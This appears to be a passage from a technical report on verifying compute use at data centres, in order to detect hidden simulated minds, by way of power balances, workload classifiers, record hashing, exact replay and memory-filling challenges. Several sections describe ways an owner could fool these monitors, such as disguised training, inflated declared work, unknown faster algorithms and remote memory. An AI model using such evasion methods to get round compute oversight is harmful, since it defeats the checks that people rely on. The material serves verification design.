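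The reactor monitors have worked well enough for the IAEA to use their results in planning. The IAEA's *Verifying the Research* (2019) says that inspectors can adjust how often they visit once they know how much plutonium a reactor has produced. Reid and colleagues are more reserved, saying that such measurements have had "some success" at a limited number of high-power reactors and that more investment could make them more capable and practical. *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013) identifies cost as one obstacle to wider use. Another is that many small reactors have no pumped cooling loop to measure. Small collections of air-cooled computers would present the same difficulty.

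The IAEA's 2011 equipment guide doesn't give the power monitor's accuracy, but a reactor monitor can be less accurate than a meter used to detect hidden minds. By the same rule of thumb, a 40-megawatt reactor could make about 13 kg of plutonium a year. A 10 per cent error in measuring its heat would leave about 1.3 kg in doubt, a sixth of a significant quantity. At the example site, a 10 per cent error in measuring the accelerators' 100 megawatts could hide enough power to run 10,000 human-like minds for a year, ten times the example threshold of 1,000 mind-years.

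A reactor's materials also hold a physical record of how much it has run. Reid and colleagues describe small pieces of hafnium that inspectors could leave in the core and analyse later. Neutrons would gradually change the metal, and inspectors could estimate the reactor's past operation from those changes. Samples of the reactor's own structure can serve the same purpose. If a heat monitor fails for a month, inspectors may therefore still be able to reconstruct what they missed. A verifier of computation who lost a month of data would have to assume that the machines could have run at full power throughout.

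Heat is also more informative about a reactor than about a computer. Each fission releases nearly the same amount of energy, so total heat gives a good estimate of the number of fissions, which limits how much plutonium the reactor could have made. A computing site has no fixed ratio of heat to operations. If the balance closes at 100 megawatts for a month, the verifier knows that about 72,000 megawatt-hours turned into heat inside the boundary. That heat could have come from new accelerators working at full speed, from older ones doing a quarter as many operations per joule, or from electric heaters that do no computation.

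## Converting power and processor time into a ceiling on computation

The number of operations a joule can power varies about 25-fold even on a single model of chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an NVIDIA A100. One joule therefore powered between about 50 billion and 1.3 trillion operations.

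### Why operations per joule vary

A chip uses energy whenever its transistors switch and charge or discharge the wires around them. Kimpson and colleagues write the energy of one operation as:

energy per operation = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

Here C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold at a given voltage), α is the fraction of that capacitance that switches at each clock tick, N is the number of operations completed per tick, and V is the supply voltage. The result depends on the owner's choice of program and settings, and a power meter outside the chip cannot measure the terms separately.

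Number format has the largest effect on energy per operation. Switching between 32-bit and 8-bit numbers changed it 13.5-fold in these measurements, because shorter numbers need less circuitry and the chip can process more of them at once.

Power also depends on the data, even if the program stays the same. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 and saw power vary by up to 67 per cent depending on the numbers in them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the speeds as 19.4 trillion operations per second when every entry had a fixed value and 18.6 trillion when the entries were random, so the random matrices took more power for slightly less work. The same paper also cites experiments by Gregersen and colleagues (2024) in which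 power changed by almost 40 per cent while the running time hardly changed.

Fetching data from a chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory beside the arithmetic circuits. In the A100 measurements, this difference changed the energy per operation by only 4 per cent, because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. A program that reused its data less would show a larger effect. Kimpson and colleagues could not vary the voltage, but they estimate from chip physics that it could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises faster than the number of operations per second.

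Some of the power a chip draws is not used for computation. An idle A100 drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Temperature also limits how fast a chip can run. Baker and colleagues note that the training speed of Meta's Llama 3 language model varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

### How much of their peak chips achieve

Utilisation has two common definitions, and the difference affects the accounts. Model utilisation counts only the operations that the task requires. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tests for AI computing systems, defines it as:

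model utilisation = model operations per second ÷ peak operations per second of all the chips

For a language model, the count of required operations usually comes from a rule of thumb of about 6 per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in training, and about 2 when the finished model is in use. Hardware utilisation also includes operations that the chips repeat. Training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, because fetching them from memory would take longer. If required operations take up 40 per cent of the peak and repeated ones another 10 per cent, model utilisation is 40 per cent and hardware utilisation is 50 per cent.

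Model utilisation can differ widely between training runs on similar hardware. Meta reached 38 to 43 per cent when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 21 per cent for a newer model trained on NVIDIA's B300 chips, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that training on a group of NVIDIA's large internal clusters averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks, compared with the 35 to 50 per cent they consider healthy.

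An honest owner can also get the figure wrong. For one job in that fleet, the software reported 54 per cent because it had miscounted the operations in an unusual model, while the chips' internal counters showed 26 per cent. The counters are more reliable than the software's formulas. In controlled tests, Pedersen and colleagues used them to predict model utilisation to within 2 percentage points after one correction. However, the counters' readings, like those of the chips' power sensors, pass through the owner's software.

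Utilisation is lowest when a language model generates its answers one token at a time. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) ran four models on an H100. While the chip processed prompts, its circuits were 73 to 97 per cent busy with the main matrix calculations in the three models of conventional design. While it generated answers for one to eight users at once, they were 6.5 to 12.7 per cent busy. Those readings overstated the useful work by a factor of 8 to 64, because the chip processes numbers in blocks of 64 rows and most of the rows were empty. On these figures, useful work took up about 0.1 to 1.6 per cent of the chip's peak.

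Hidden minds might run just as inefficiently. At 1 per cent utilisation, a mind that needs 10^15 operations per second would occupy 100 accelerators instead of one, and would be much easier to detect. But a verifier can't assume the community's software will be this inefficient.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that makers' headline figures for peak performance often assume the chip skips certain zeros, a shortcut that roughly doubles the rating. Besides a number format, the communities would have to agree on whether to count this shortcut, or their ceilings could differ by a factor of two.

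### Three conversion methods

Baker and colleagues propose three ways, labelled options A, B and C, to check whether declared work explains what a site's machines did.

Option A works in chip-hours. The verifier counts the hours that accelerators were active, for which an electricity meter on each server's supply may be enough. It then calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have taken:

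chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × model utilisation)

The verifier deliberately assumes high utilisation. If the community's software is more efficient than the verifier thinks, the declared work took fewer hours than the formula gives, and the machines had time for other work.

Option B works in operations. The verifier multiplies the power at each moment by the number of operations the chip could perform per joule, and adds up the results over the period:

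total operations = sum over time of (power × operations per joule)

operations accounted for = declared model operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)

The ratio in the second line allows for repeated operations. The most cautious value is 1, which allows for none. With a higher value, a community could attribute hidden work to repetition. The verifier can set a higher limit if the community agrees to stay within it.

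Option C returns to chip-hours, but the verifier counts an hour as explained only if its physical signature, such as the pattern of power use over time, matches a workload the verifier has confirmed. Baker and colleagues warn that someone might complete a workload in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and recommend research into whether this is possible.

Options A and B conflict when the declared work is training. Efficient training usually repeats some operations, and forbidding repetition would make it substantially less efficient, so a verifier cannot assume both the best possible model utilisation and no repetition. Running a finished model normally repeats no operations, so the conflict does not arise there.

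Both options could also make an honest community look guilty. If the verifier assumes 90 per cent utilisation and the community achieves 40, more than half the chip-hours will be unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice and giving the community technical help to reach it. They note that around 50 per cent is already common in training.

Under Option B, a power reading may also be consistent with several workloads that involve different numbers of operations, a difficulty Baker and colleagues call a "menu of options". Suppose one server could have done 100 units of workload X or 200 of Y, and another could have done 200 of X or 100 of Y. An owner who reported 100 units of each might have done 200 of each. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only combinations that make nearly the best use of the servers.

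### The example site over 30 days

In 30 days, the example site's 100,000 accelerators provide 72 million chip-hours. At their peak of 10^15 operations per second each, they could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations, or about 8,200 mind-years. If the community declares 10^26 model operations, the verifier confirms them, and nothing else ran, then model utilisation was about 39 per cent, similar to Llama 3's.

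Under option A, an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent accounts for 56 million chip-hours. The remaining 16 million chip-hours could have held about 1,900 mind-years of hidden computation at full speed.

For option B, suppose the rack meters show an average of 65 megawatts, and each accelerator, with its share of the server, draws 300 watts when idle and 1,000 watts at its peak rate. The extra 700 watts correspond to 0.7 picojoules per operation. Idle power takes 30 of the 65 megawatts, and the remaining 35 could power 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half the site's peak. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

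| Option | Assumption | Operations ceiling for 30 days | Unexplained computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best achievable utilisation is 40 per cent | 1.1 × 10^26 | 290 mind-years |
| A | Best achievable utilisation is 50 per cent | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1,900 mind-years |
| A | Best achievable utilisation is 90 per cent | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4,700 mind-years |
| B | 300 watts idle, 0.7 picojoules per operation, no repeated operations | 1.3 × 10^26 | 940 mind-years |
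| B | The same, but allowing one repeated operation for every four declared | 1.3 × 10^26 | 150 mind-years |
| B | Idle power could be as low as 200 watts | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2,100 mind-years |
| B | Energy per operation could be half as much | 2.6 × 10^26 | 5,000 mind-years |

Although the community hid nothing, every row leaves some computation unexplained. Even the smallest remainder, repeated every month, would total about 1,800 mind-years a year, well above the example threshold of 1,000. In the last row, the energy reading doesn't lower the ceiling. If the data could halve the energy per operation, roughly the range that Kimpson and colleagues measured, 35 megawatts would be enough to run every accelerator at its peak, so the verifier could have set the same ceiling by counting the chips.

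### The most a power meter could miss

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation a power reading cannot rule out when the owner is trying to deceive the verifier. They assume that the meter is perfect, that nobody can forge its readings, and that the declared work took place. For their main result, they also assume that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. The owner controls everything else, including the data, the clock speed and what the machine does when idle.

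The measured energy is then a sum of three parts:

energy = declared operations × their energy cost + hidden operations × their energy cost + idle energy

The verifier knows each energy cost only within a range, so it can raise an alarm only if the total is higher than an honest run could ever produce. If the declared work used less energy than it might have, the difference could have powered something else without causing an alarm. The energy reading therefore limits hidden work to:

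hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of their energy cost + range of idle energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

Hidden work also needs time on the machine. If the declared work would fill a fraction h of the period at peak speed, hidden work can have at most the remaining 1 − h. The bound is the smaller of these two limits, and Kimpson and colleagues use the value of h that makes the bound largest. They express the bound as a fraction of the operations the machine could perform in the same period at its published peak rate in the declared number format.

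For declared 16-bit work on an A100, this worst case is 1.16, meaning the verifier cannot rule out hidden operations equal to 116 per cent of the machine's 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

The measurements behind the bound are simple enough to check. Declared operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each, and hidden 8-bit operations cost at least 0.51. Idle power is uncertain by 41.2 watts, and the A100's peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In units of the machine's 16-bit capacity, the two limits are:

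energy limit = 2.14h + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work makes the honest total more uncertain. The time limit falls as h rises, and the two limits cross at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16.

A real machine may not be able to reach this worst case, which sets every uncertain quantity to the value most favourable to the owner at the same time. The bound falls to 0.91 with the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured instead of the published peaks. They also ran pairs of jobs that used nearly the same energy, one with hidden work and one without, and the largest amount of hidden work that did not trigger their alarm was 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for their A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, if their measured ranges cover everything an owner could do.

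The researchers could not control the chip's clock, so their ranges omit most of the effect of voltage, which could raise the bound. They measured energy with the chip's built-in counter; an external meter would have its own calibration error and might include the energy used for cooling. All the results are for one model of chip, and how to extend the bound to a whole site remains an open question.

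### How further checks lower the bound

Each row of the table below adds a condition to those above it. The last column applies the same fractions to the example site, only to show their scale.

| What the verifier can establish | Bound | Human-like minds at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 116,000 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, by re-running it at the same clock speed and with the same use of memory | 0.34 | 34,000 |
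| That any hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two neural-network programs the researchers measured | 0.071 | 7,100 |
| That the machine was busy throughout, so its idle power stayed within a narrower range | 0.059 | 5,900 |

Even the lowest bound is nearly six times the example threshold of 1,000 minds running all year. If the machine could also report its idle power through a channel the verifier trusted, the bound would fall to 0.030, still three times the threshold.

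Re-running the declared work lowers the bound because it shows how much energy that work should have used. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that energy measurements from the verifier's machine would match the owner's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. When they repeated the measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, which would give a bound of 0.29 to 0.32. The mismatch between chips from different makers might be 0.2 picojoules per operation, which would give a bound of about 0.54. The verifier also needs to know the clock speed at which the original work ran. Without it, re-running barely lowers the bound from about 1. No method of observing the clock is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually detect it.

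Restricting what the hidden work could be gives the largest proportional drop in the bound, from 0.34 to 0.071. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which produces nothing useful. Part of a language model running on real text used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much. For an AI treaty, it may be reasonable to restrict the hidden work in this way. It may also be reasonable to assume that a hidden training run would use 16-bit numbers, which by itself lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66.

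A verifier looking for minds has much less basis for such assumptions. Nobody knows which number format a simulated mind would use or how much energy its operations would use. Re-running a declared mind could also repeat its suffering. If the verifier can neither re-run the declared work nor restrict the hidden work, the narrower range for idle power lowers the bound only from 1.16 to 1.12.

The time limit falls to zero when h reaches 1, so a fully occupied machine would have no time for hidden work. For the time limit to keep hidden 8-bit work below 1 per cent of the machine's capacity, declared work would have to reach 99.5 per cent of the peak. Real training runs reach only 20 to 50 per cent, which leaves far too much time for hidden work.

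### Recognising a workload from its power

The bound uses only the total energy over a period. How power rises and falls within that period can also show what kind of program is running, and option C relies on this. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and took 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, both in training and in use, and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip.

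A program trained on these recordings could distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Training was especially easy to recognise because power regularly drops for a moment when the chip pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the model. Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the detector on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its training data. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

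The chip's own sensors can work nearly as well if nobody has tampered with them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded power, temperature, memory use and other quantities once a second on nine models of NVIDIA processor. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It detected 43 to 87 per cent of training disguised by the hardest methods that were new to it.

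A meter for a whole site is much easier to install than a sensor on every chip, but it combines the signals of thousands of chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the regular rhythm of large training runs, in which all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. It needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Against the most effective disguise, it detected training in as few as 27 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day it detected at least 87 per cent of runs.

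All of those site-wide results come from simulated power data, because real measurements from large sites are proprietary. The model of training power is based on published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. The method detects regular cycles in power use rather than training itself, so other repetitive programs can trigger it. It would also miss a workload without a regular cycle, which might include a simulated mind.

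### Checking for anything undeclared

A verifier looking for minds would do better with a test that needs no examples of them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built such a test by recording the current of an H200 during declared work and flagging anything that looked different. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings. The test flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including disguised training, although it had been given no examples of either. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

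The same test was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. This is encouraging for a welfare floor, since an unfamiliar simulation might stand out in the same way. But the experiment used one small language model on one chip, with a narrow range of declared work. A community with thousands of varied programs would need recordings of them all. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, the example site's 100,000 accelerators would also produce about 270,000 false alarms a day.

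The recordings of declared work need careful supervision. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would soon notice the mistake. Corrupted recordings can be worse, because the test may stop detecting hidden work without raising any alarms on declared work. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly run known prohibited work to confirm that the alarm still sounds. This trial work has to resemble whatever might be hidden. For a welfare floor, that could mean creating a mind to test the alarm, unless engineers could build a similar program that they were confident felt nothing.

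Identifying the type of workload can tighten the limit on how much computation took place, though it does not measure the amount. In the A100 experiments, knowing that a program used 16-bit numbers narrowed the range of possible energy per operation from 25-fold to twofold. An unfamiliar pattern can also reveal hidden work too small to show up in the total energy. But classifying a workload as inference does not distinguish a chip running at 1 per cent of its peak from one running at 50 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor recorded only changes in current, not steady current, so it could not have measured the total energy used.

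None of these experiments included a simulated mind. A detailed brain simulation might produce a pattern like that of a scientific program, while a mind built from a neural network might produce one much like that of ordinary inference. If a community had declared similar inference, the mind might pass the test for undeclared work as part of that inference.

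## Comparing declared work with the ceiling

With an operations ceiling and a list of confirmed workloads, the verifier can close the books for a period:

unexplained computation = operations ceiling − verified declared work

If the example site runs for a whole year as it did in the 30-day example, the energy readings give a ceiling of 50,000 mind-years at 0.7 picojoules per operation. The declared work comes to about 38,600 mind-years, which leaves about 11,400 unexplained even though the community hid nothing.

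Honest nuclear operators don't have this problem, because their MUF should average zero over many periods. An honest computing site shows a surplus every time, because the ceiling assumes efficient use. The verifier therefore has to estimate how large that surplus should be, and look for anything above it:

excess = unexplained computation − expected honest surplus

A poor estimate of the excess can cause false alarms or let hidden work go undetected. Suppose the excess averages 11,400 mind-years when the community hides nothing, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the verifier sets its alarm for 5 per cent false alarms. If the verifier expects an excess of 8,000, the alarm will go off in about 96 per cent of the years in which nothing is hidden. If it expects 15,000, the community can hide 3,600 mind-years every year with only a 5 per cent chance of setting off the alarm each time.

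Estimating the honest surplus from the site's own history is risky, because if the community ran hidden minds from the first day, the verifier would count them as part of the normal surplus. It would be safer for the verifier to run the declared programs, tuned by good engineers, on its own computers and measure the energy they need. Baker and colleagues suggest using results from similar workloads or a theoretical model of the hardware, but expect significant errors to remain. They also point out that an owner may have a good reason to run machines inefficiently, such as giving users faster answers. The verifier could check this by having customers time the replies.

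### What a 1 per cent error could conceal

The uncertainty in the excess combines the errors in the ceiling, the declared work and the expected surplus. If the errors are independent, their squares add, as in a nuclear balance. Suppose the combined standard deviation is 1 per cent of the site's yearly capacity, or 1,000 mind-years. By the 3.3σ rule, the verifier could reliably detect hidden work only if it totalled at least about 3,300 mind-years, more than three times the example threshold. Even 1 per cent is optimistic, since the lowest bound from the A100 experiments still allowed for hidden work equal to 3 per cent of the machine's capacity.

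Detecting a single mind running all year requires an accuracy of about three parts in a million, or about 300 watts on a load of 100 megawatts. A 1 per cent error in measuring the power of just one of the site's 3,125 racks would be slightly larger than that. A good grid meter, accurate to 0.2 per cent, is several hundred times too coarse.

The verifier can also draw smaller boundaries or calculate balances more often. The table assumes that every balance has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the capacity it covers.

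| How the verifier divides the year's accounts | Smallest excess detectable in one balance | Smallest yearly total detectable if errors are random | Smallest yearly total detectable if all balances share one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One balance for the whole site | 3,300 mind-years | 3,300 mind-years | 3,300 mind-years |
| 12 monthly balances | 270 | 950 | 3,300 |
| 365 daily balances | 9 | 170 | 3,300 |
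| 100 halls of 1,000 accelerators, one yearly balance each | 33 | 330 | 3,300 |

With a separate balance for each hall, 100 hidden minds in one hall would be easy to detect. However, 100 separate tests, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, would produce about five false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent, the verifier would have to raise each hall's alarm level, which would increase the smallest detectable excess in a hall from 33 to about 49 mind-years.

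The largest errors are probably shared across halls. Meter noise may vary from day to day, but a wrong assumption about energy per operation affects every hall in the same direction every day. The verifier can remove some of this error by comparing halls that run the same programs on the same chips, because a hall that uses unusually large amounts of energy for its declared work will stand out. The verifier would miss the hidden work if the community hid the same amount in every hall.

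### Checking the amount of declared work

The figure for declared work depends on the community's records. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using hashes to stop an owner from rewriting such records later. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different hash.

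Devices on the site's network links copy the traffic and send the verifier only its hashes, while the community keeps the data. Months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. Any data the community has altered will no longer match its hash. The community passes the matching data to computers in an isolated room on the site, and these computers re-run the work and compare the results. Cankaya recommends at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the community, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The computers release a verdict only if the results from all the sets agree, so the verifier normally learns little more than whether the records passed. Cryptographic proofs, or secure processors like those Petrie and colleagues propose, might eventually confirm a workload without re-running it, which would matter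 most for workloads that contain minds.

*Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network device of this kind, intended to help an operator prove that a cluster ran no undeclared workloads. It should work better against a secret AI service than against a hidden simulation. A service has to receive requests and send answers, and the community would have to explain that traffic. If the community only wants a sealed simulated world to run, it needs no further traffic once the world is loaded. Cankaya mainly considers a different case, in which violators need to get the results of their secret work out of the building.

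The verifier can check a sample of records with the same formula that inspectors use for processors. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false, however many there are. Some records represent much more work than others, so the chance of choosing a record should be proportional to the operations it claims. At the example site, 3,000 successful checks would then give the verifier 95 per cent confidence that false claims total no more than about 39 mind-years. Lowering that limit to one mind-year would take about 116,000 successful checks.

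That many checks would be practical for language models. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Re-running 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, or just over an hour on one accelerator at its peak. At that rate, 116,000 checks would take about a day and a half. Sampling could therefore make the declared side of the balance far more precise than the ceiling, provided that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

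### Repeating a computation exactly

A check is most useful if an honest re-run gives exactly the same result. Language model outputs often appear not to be exactly repeatable, because chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Auditors who accept approximate matches leave some room for an owner to change the software or add hidden work.

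Cankaya found that an auditor can usually reproduce the results of ordinary inference software exactly if they know five things: the chip model, the language model's exact parameters, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. The exceptions were programs that add numbers in whatever order the chip finishes them. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step the chip makes. It reproduced results from four models of NVIDIA chip, and in one test on a small language model it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared.

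Chips often process several requests together in a batch, and adding a request can change the rounding in the others. An undeclared request might therefore leave traces in the exact results of declared ones. But batch size did not affect the results of reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and some newer software removes the effect altogether. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that preserves the effect.

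Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference because common training programs contain more steps in which the order of addition varies. Cankaya's experiments covered only inference. Some software keeps the order constant, and Cankaya reports that leading developers already prefer it. Without such software, the verifier can re-run training between two neighbouring saved copies of the model and accept a close match. Baker and colleagues warn that an owner could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one run. Only the joins would be wrong, and a random sample would probably miss them, so Baker and colleagues recommend applying a low-compute test to every piece.

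A site that runs many kinds of software is also harder to check. For an AI treaty, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could sometimes confirm that a program is not AI, or that the owner could move it to less specialised chips. A welfare floor can't exempt such programs, because a physics or biology simulation might contain the mind that inspectors are looking for. The verifier could save the state of a simulation at intervals and re-run randomly chosen stretches. But engineers would first have to make each program repeatable, and a community might have thousands of programs.

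### Declared work that took less computation than claimed

Even an exact re-run doesn't prove that the community's machines performed every operation in a declared program. The program might contain a long calculation whose result it never uses. The verifier would perform that calculation and get the declared answer, but the community could have skipped the calculation, got the same answer, and used the time for something else.

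Baker and colleagues describe two other ways to inflate declared work. An owner could run a job once and declare it several times, or declare a large model whose answers a smaller program can predict. If the community inflated its declared work by 5 per cent, it could hide about 1,900 mind-years of undeclared work a year, nearly twice the example threshold.

The verifier can search for duplicates and require owners to reuse saved results where that is reasonable. It can also ask for intermediate values from inside a model, because a program that only predicts the final answers would not produce them. Baker and colleagues think unused calculations would be the hardest to detect. They suggest looking for these with compilers, which already remove some unnecessary steps from programs, and with AI models that read code.

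### Algorithms the verifier does not know

The community might also know a faster way to get the same results. For example, to multiply two large matrices, a programmer can divide each into quarters and perform eight smaller multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough. If nearly all the declared work were matrix multiplication and the verifier knew only the older method, a community that secretly applied Strassen's method once in each large multiplication could save almost an eighth of the operations. At the example site, that would free about 4,800 mind-years a year.

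No purely physical measurement could rule this out. Meters can put an upper limit on how many operations the machines performed, but how many operations a result requires is a mathematical question, and nobody has proved the minimum for most useful programs. Even with a more accurate meter, the verifier would still be uncertain how much of the measured work the declared results needed.

Physical measurements can still provide clues because, as Baker and colleagues suggest, a more efficient method might change the pattern of power use. Exact replay may help even more, because Strassen's method rounds numbers differently. To escape notice, the community would have to reproduce the older method's rounding errors, which could use up much of the computation it had saved. The verifier can also keep old records and check them again as its knowledge improves. Cankaya observes that an owner would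 then have to anticipate what future software might detect.

### Shutting down idle machines under seal

The verifier can also reduce the surplus by limiting how many idle machines the community can use. Suppose the community moves its declared work onto 80,000 accelerators and switches off the other 20,000 for the year. Inspectors disconnect and seal the unused racks and check that their meters read zero. The declared work would then use about 48 per cent of the remaining machines' peak capacity, instead of 39 per cent of the whole site's.

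This would remove 20,000 mind-years from the ceiling the verifier gets by counting chips. It would also make the energy estimate more precise. If an idle accelerator and its share of the server might draw anywhere from 200 to 300 watts, the total uncertainty for 20,000 of them is 2 megawatts, enough to power about 2,900 human-like minds at 0.7 picojoules per operation.

Checking that machines are off is much simpler than checking what they do when they are on. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note on cryptographic approaches, acknowledges that inspectors could confirm a shutdown by visiting large data centres and looking for heavy use of power and cooling. However, sealed machines can't help with a sudden rise in demand, so a community could keep some spare machines behind electronic seals that record when they are opened. The verifier would add those machines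 back to the ceiling from the time their seals were opened.

### Filling memory with random data

For machines that must stay switched on, the verifier could try to leave no memory free for a hidden program. In the simplest version in the research note, the verifier sends a processor enough random data to fill 99 per cent of its memory and asks for all of it back at the end of the period. If the data return intact, any other program that ran during the period had to work mostly within the remaining 1 per cent, which is 0.8 gigabytes on an H100. If each synapse takes one byte and the number of synapses is proportional to the number of neurons, even a copy of a bee's brain would need at least a gigabyte, though a mind designed from scratch might need less.

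The processor could also move the random data to a disk and retrieve them later. To prevent this, the verifier can ask frequent questions with short deadlines. In a more elaborate version, the verifier sends a short random number, from which the processor slowly calculates enough data to fill its memory. Each later question requires the processor to read all the stored data, and the deadline is too short for it to recalculate them. If the questions come quickly enough, the processor has little time for anything else. The note's author calls the protocol "very brittle", expects the document to contain major errors, and had not checked whether the method would work on an H100.

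Timed challenges have worked on small devices. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) used them to look for malicious software on a cheap ARM processor. The device had to calculate a polynomial using random numbers and the entire contents of its fast memory. A malicious program could avoid the check only by moving to slower memory, and the delay would expose it. The system checked 192 kilobytes in about 10 seconds, going through the memory 500 times, and could detect a malicious program of a single instruction.

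Unlike most declared workloads, this calculation has a proven minimum amount of work, which other researchers established in a mathematical model of a computer. For a polynomial of degree d whose coefficients depend on k random numbers, a correct answer takes at least (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles and k + 22 words of memory, apart from a tiny chance of a lucky guess. If real chips behaved like the model, the verifier wouldn't have to worry about an unknown faster algorithm. Doku and Dinda note that real hardware has timing variations the model omits. An H100 also has about 400,000 times as much memory as their test checked.

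Work on data-centre machines has only begun. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey from the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports a test on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, that filled more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of main memory and an attached disk. The team also measured how fast a server with NVIDIA H200 accelerators could generate the data needed to fill memory. They used this to estimate that filling one shelf of a newer GB200 system, excluding its disks, would take about 43 minutes. Doing this daily would use 3 per cent of the machine's time.

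Disks would make the process much slower. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. Filling the 15 terabytes of storage on the GB200 shelf at that rate would take about a day. Writing to several drives at once might help, but samdorey and colleagues had not yet tested whether that was feasible.

The data come from a long chain of hashes, each depending on earlier ones, so a machine that has discarded an answer must repeat part of the chain to recover it. That would take at least 65,536 hashes, and the server's main processor could calculate only about 40,900 in the 1 millisecond allowed for a reply. The machine therefore can't recalculate the answer in time, but it might be able to fetch it from another server. Cankaya estimates that this takes only 1 or 2 microseconds, compared with about 0.1 for reading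 local memory. The difference should be measurable, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timed challenge over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Until someone demonstrates this, the verifier would have to disconnect each machine from the others or fill the memory of all of them at the same time. The verifier would also have to account for the memory in network switches and the small amount, probably under a gigabyte per system, that the operating software needs.

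Filling memory also erases whatever was there before, which is a serious drawback when the memory might contain minds. The community could move its declared minds to another machine first, but a successful test could destroy a hidden mind without anyone learning that it had existed. Sealing empty machines, or filling their memory before they have run a workload, would avoid this. On machines already in use, the verifier would do better to examine what is stored before erasing anything.

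### Responding to an ambiguous balance

Suppose the example site's excess is 2,000 mind-years, twice its standard deviation. An honest site would show an excess at least that large in about 2 per cent of years. If 50 honest communities each have such a site, the chance that at least one will show such an excess in a given year is about 68 per cent. The verifier would be wrong to treat each case as proof of abuse, but if it ignored every such case, a community could use that to hide undeclared computation.

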